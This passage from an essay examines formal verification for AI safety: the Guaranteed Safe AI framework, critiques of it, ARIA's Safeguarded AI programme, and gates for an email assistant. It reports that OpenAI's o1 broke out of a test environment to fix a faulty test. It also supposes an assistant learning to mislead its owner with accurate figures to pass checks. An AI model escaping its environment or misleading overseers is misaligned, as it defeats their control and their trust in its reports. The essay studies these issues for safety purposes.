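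The evidence for this argument is good, but Gwern uses "action" very broadly. Choosing which words to attend to counts as an action, and so does asking the owner about $500, though neither requires access to her bank account. AlphaGo learned from millions of moves without being able to affect anything beyond a simulated board. The examples show that a system becomes more capable when it is free to choose data and computation. They are much weaker evidence that broad permissions have the same effect, and a designer can allow those choices without granting broad permissions.

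The two are harder to separate when a system can get the knowledge only by interacting with the world. Finding out whether a drug works takes a trial, and learning to serve customers takes practice with real customers. If the system's experiments have to pass through a gate, the gate limits what the system can learn.

Removing a system's tools also doesn't remove what it learned while it had them. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that training for effectiveness makes AIs more driven whether or not engineers want this, and cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. An older post, *Tools want to become agents*, reaches a related conclusion without assuming any drive. If someone asks a planning tool for the best way to use all available resources, those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act directly.

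No gate on tool calls would block such a recommendation, because the system only writes text. Navigation software already affects the world this way. Gwern points out that Google Maps controls no cars, but thousands of drivers following its directions can make traffic worse for everyone.

### Adding the world to the proof

To prove something about harm, a proof has to cover what happens after an action. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with three components:

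- A world model describes mathematically what an AI's outputs would cause.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI's outputs meet the specification according to the world model.

The AI itself can remain a black box, as it can behind a payment gate, but the framework adds a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that without one, we can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, not what the outputs lead to. For example, we could verify that the assistant sends no payment request above $500, but not that its owner doesn't lose money to a fraud.

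"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. Near the bottom is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Higher up are models of cause and effect that experts have audited, and then models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The top level has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The payment cap comes close to this level. It can hold in nearly any world because it restricts so little of what happens there. Apart from the trusted base, it assumes nothing about plumbers, fraud or the state of the economy.

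A world model can be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues include a calculation for this. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 0.1%, this gives about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so guarantees of this kind suit short plans or very accurate models.

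Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, both co-authors of the framework, had published a more ambitious version in 2023. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, engineers would start with simple devices, such as sensors and processors, that come with proofs based on physics, and combine them into larger systems with proofs of their own. The examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time. Tegmark and Omohundro would also replace neural networks with ordinary code where possible. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. Automated software extracted its method as a Python program, and the researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and addition is an easy case because everyone knows what the right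 answer is.

### Dickson's objection

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can represent the relevant parts of the world in symbols accurately enough. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof addressed bugs in the code, but it did not guarantee a safe landing or rule out a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

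Biology is harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes, which was close to the limit of what was possible. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus affects a person would require simulating a body of 36 trillion cells for years, and also measuring its starting state. Misinformation may be harder still, because a genuine photograph can mislead when presented out of context, and a chatbot's designers cannot know who will eventually see its answers. Dickson also asks how buyers could tell that the machine they receive is the one the proof describes.

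Nora Ammann, another co-author of the framework, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, it may state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. For viruses, one could reject every sequence with a protein that could get the virus into a human cell. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as the Linux verifier rejects some safe programs. The approach does answer the objection that a full simulation is needed.

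The check still requires a great deal of biology. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals of this kind require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The check also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, in which someone inserts a sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

Omohundro's version, in a comment under Ammann's post, avoids the problem. A board of experts would approve a list of safe sequences, and a gatekeeper in the synthesiser would block all others, so the gatekeeper would need no model of the body. The experts would still have to judge harm, but they would do so in advance, and the proof would cover only whether the machine makes only sequences on their list.

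Some of the other replies are less convincing. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must have an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. But a fraudster needs to predict only one victim well enough, whereas a guarantee has to cover every user. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. That is an advantage because people can then dispute the assumptions, which could still be false.

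Dickson overstates the proposal by describing its aim as a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that a specification may limit the probability of harm. Ammann adds that monitors could compare events with the model's predictions and switch to a simple backup controller when the two diverge. In a power grid, this could prevent a wrong model from causing a blackout. A backup controller is less useful for an assistant, because it cannot undo the effect of an email the owner has already read.

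The two sides nearly agree on this. Ammann doesn't think the approach is promising for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally. Ammann recommends it for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains. A commenter who attended the workshop where the framework was drafted complains that its advocates cite closed domains to argue that it is feasible, but the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. The complaint seems fair to me, because securing a power grid, though valuable, doesn't guarantee that a chatbot is safe.

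### What the programme did next

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. Dalrymple set it up to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build support for allowing powerful AI to act only through gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled its plan to train specialised AI systems because general models were improving so fast that they would soon have the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. According to Ammann, by May 2026 timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, and cybersecurity had become the initial focus. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

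The change of course doesn't prove Dickson right. The stated reasons were rapid progress in AI and the politics of gatekeepers, and the programme still aims to reach energy and transport. But it has started with firewalls, where the formal model fits best because a firewall's environment consists largely of the messages it handles. An earlier American programme, HACMS, had already shown that verified software components could withstand sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with a crew.

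Even when proving is faster, people must also choose what to prove. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to read and approve.

### Five rules for the assistant

The owner of the email assistant might want all of the following rules. They run from the easiest to guarantee to the hardest.

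| Rule | What can enforce it | What the guarantee assumes, beyond correct software |
|---|---|---|
| Never write outside this folder | Structure | No other tool can write files |
| Never pay anyone more than $500 a day | A gate | The clock is right, and the gate knows which accounts belong to the same person |
| Never let anyone but the accountant learn what is in the tax return | A gate with labels | Every copy keeps its label, and nothing leaks through timing |
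| Never pay for work that nobody did | Judgement | Someone reliable reports whether the work took place |
| Never mislead the user | Judgement | Someone can tell what a message will lead her to believe |

A capability for a single folder enforces the folder rule, so no component has to make a decision while the assistant runs. The payment rule needs a gate that keeps a daily total. The tax rule needs labels as well, and enforcing it will block some harmless emails.

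The computer has no record that shows whether the plumber fixed the tap. The owner can replace this rule with one that a gate can enforce, such as "no payment until I have confirmed the work". She then judges the work herself, so the guarantee is only as reliable as her inspection.

The last rule is the hardest to replace. Suppose the plumber quoted $300 and then sends an invoice for $480. The assistant writes, "The invoice is $480, which is within your limit." Both statements are true, but whether they mislead the owner depends on whether she remembers the quote. Forbidding only lies wouldn't prevent this. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that verifying that a system never says what it believes to be false would require a reliable way to read its beliefs from the network.

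A gate could check that every amount in a message matches a document, but this message would pass. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that checks that substitute for the property we want tend to fail once a system optimises for them. If training rewarded the assistant for passing the check and for getting payments approved, it might learn to mislead with accurate numbers. A second model could judge each message instead, but it could also make mistakes.

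The designer can protect particular facts by keeping the assistant from writing them. Before each payment, ordinary software could take the recipient, the amount and the original quote directly from the records and show them to the owner. This would expose the $480 invoice, but only because someone had thought to include the quote.

Ammann suggests a more general limit on what a system can do through its answers. The system would have to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then choose only whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit. This could work for the total of a list of invoices, but not for a summary of the plumber's email, because many different summaries would be correct. If the assistant can choose among 1,024 of them, it has ten bits with which to influence its owner, and the proof would not cover how it uses them.
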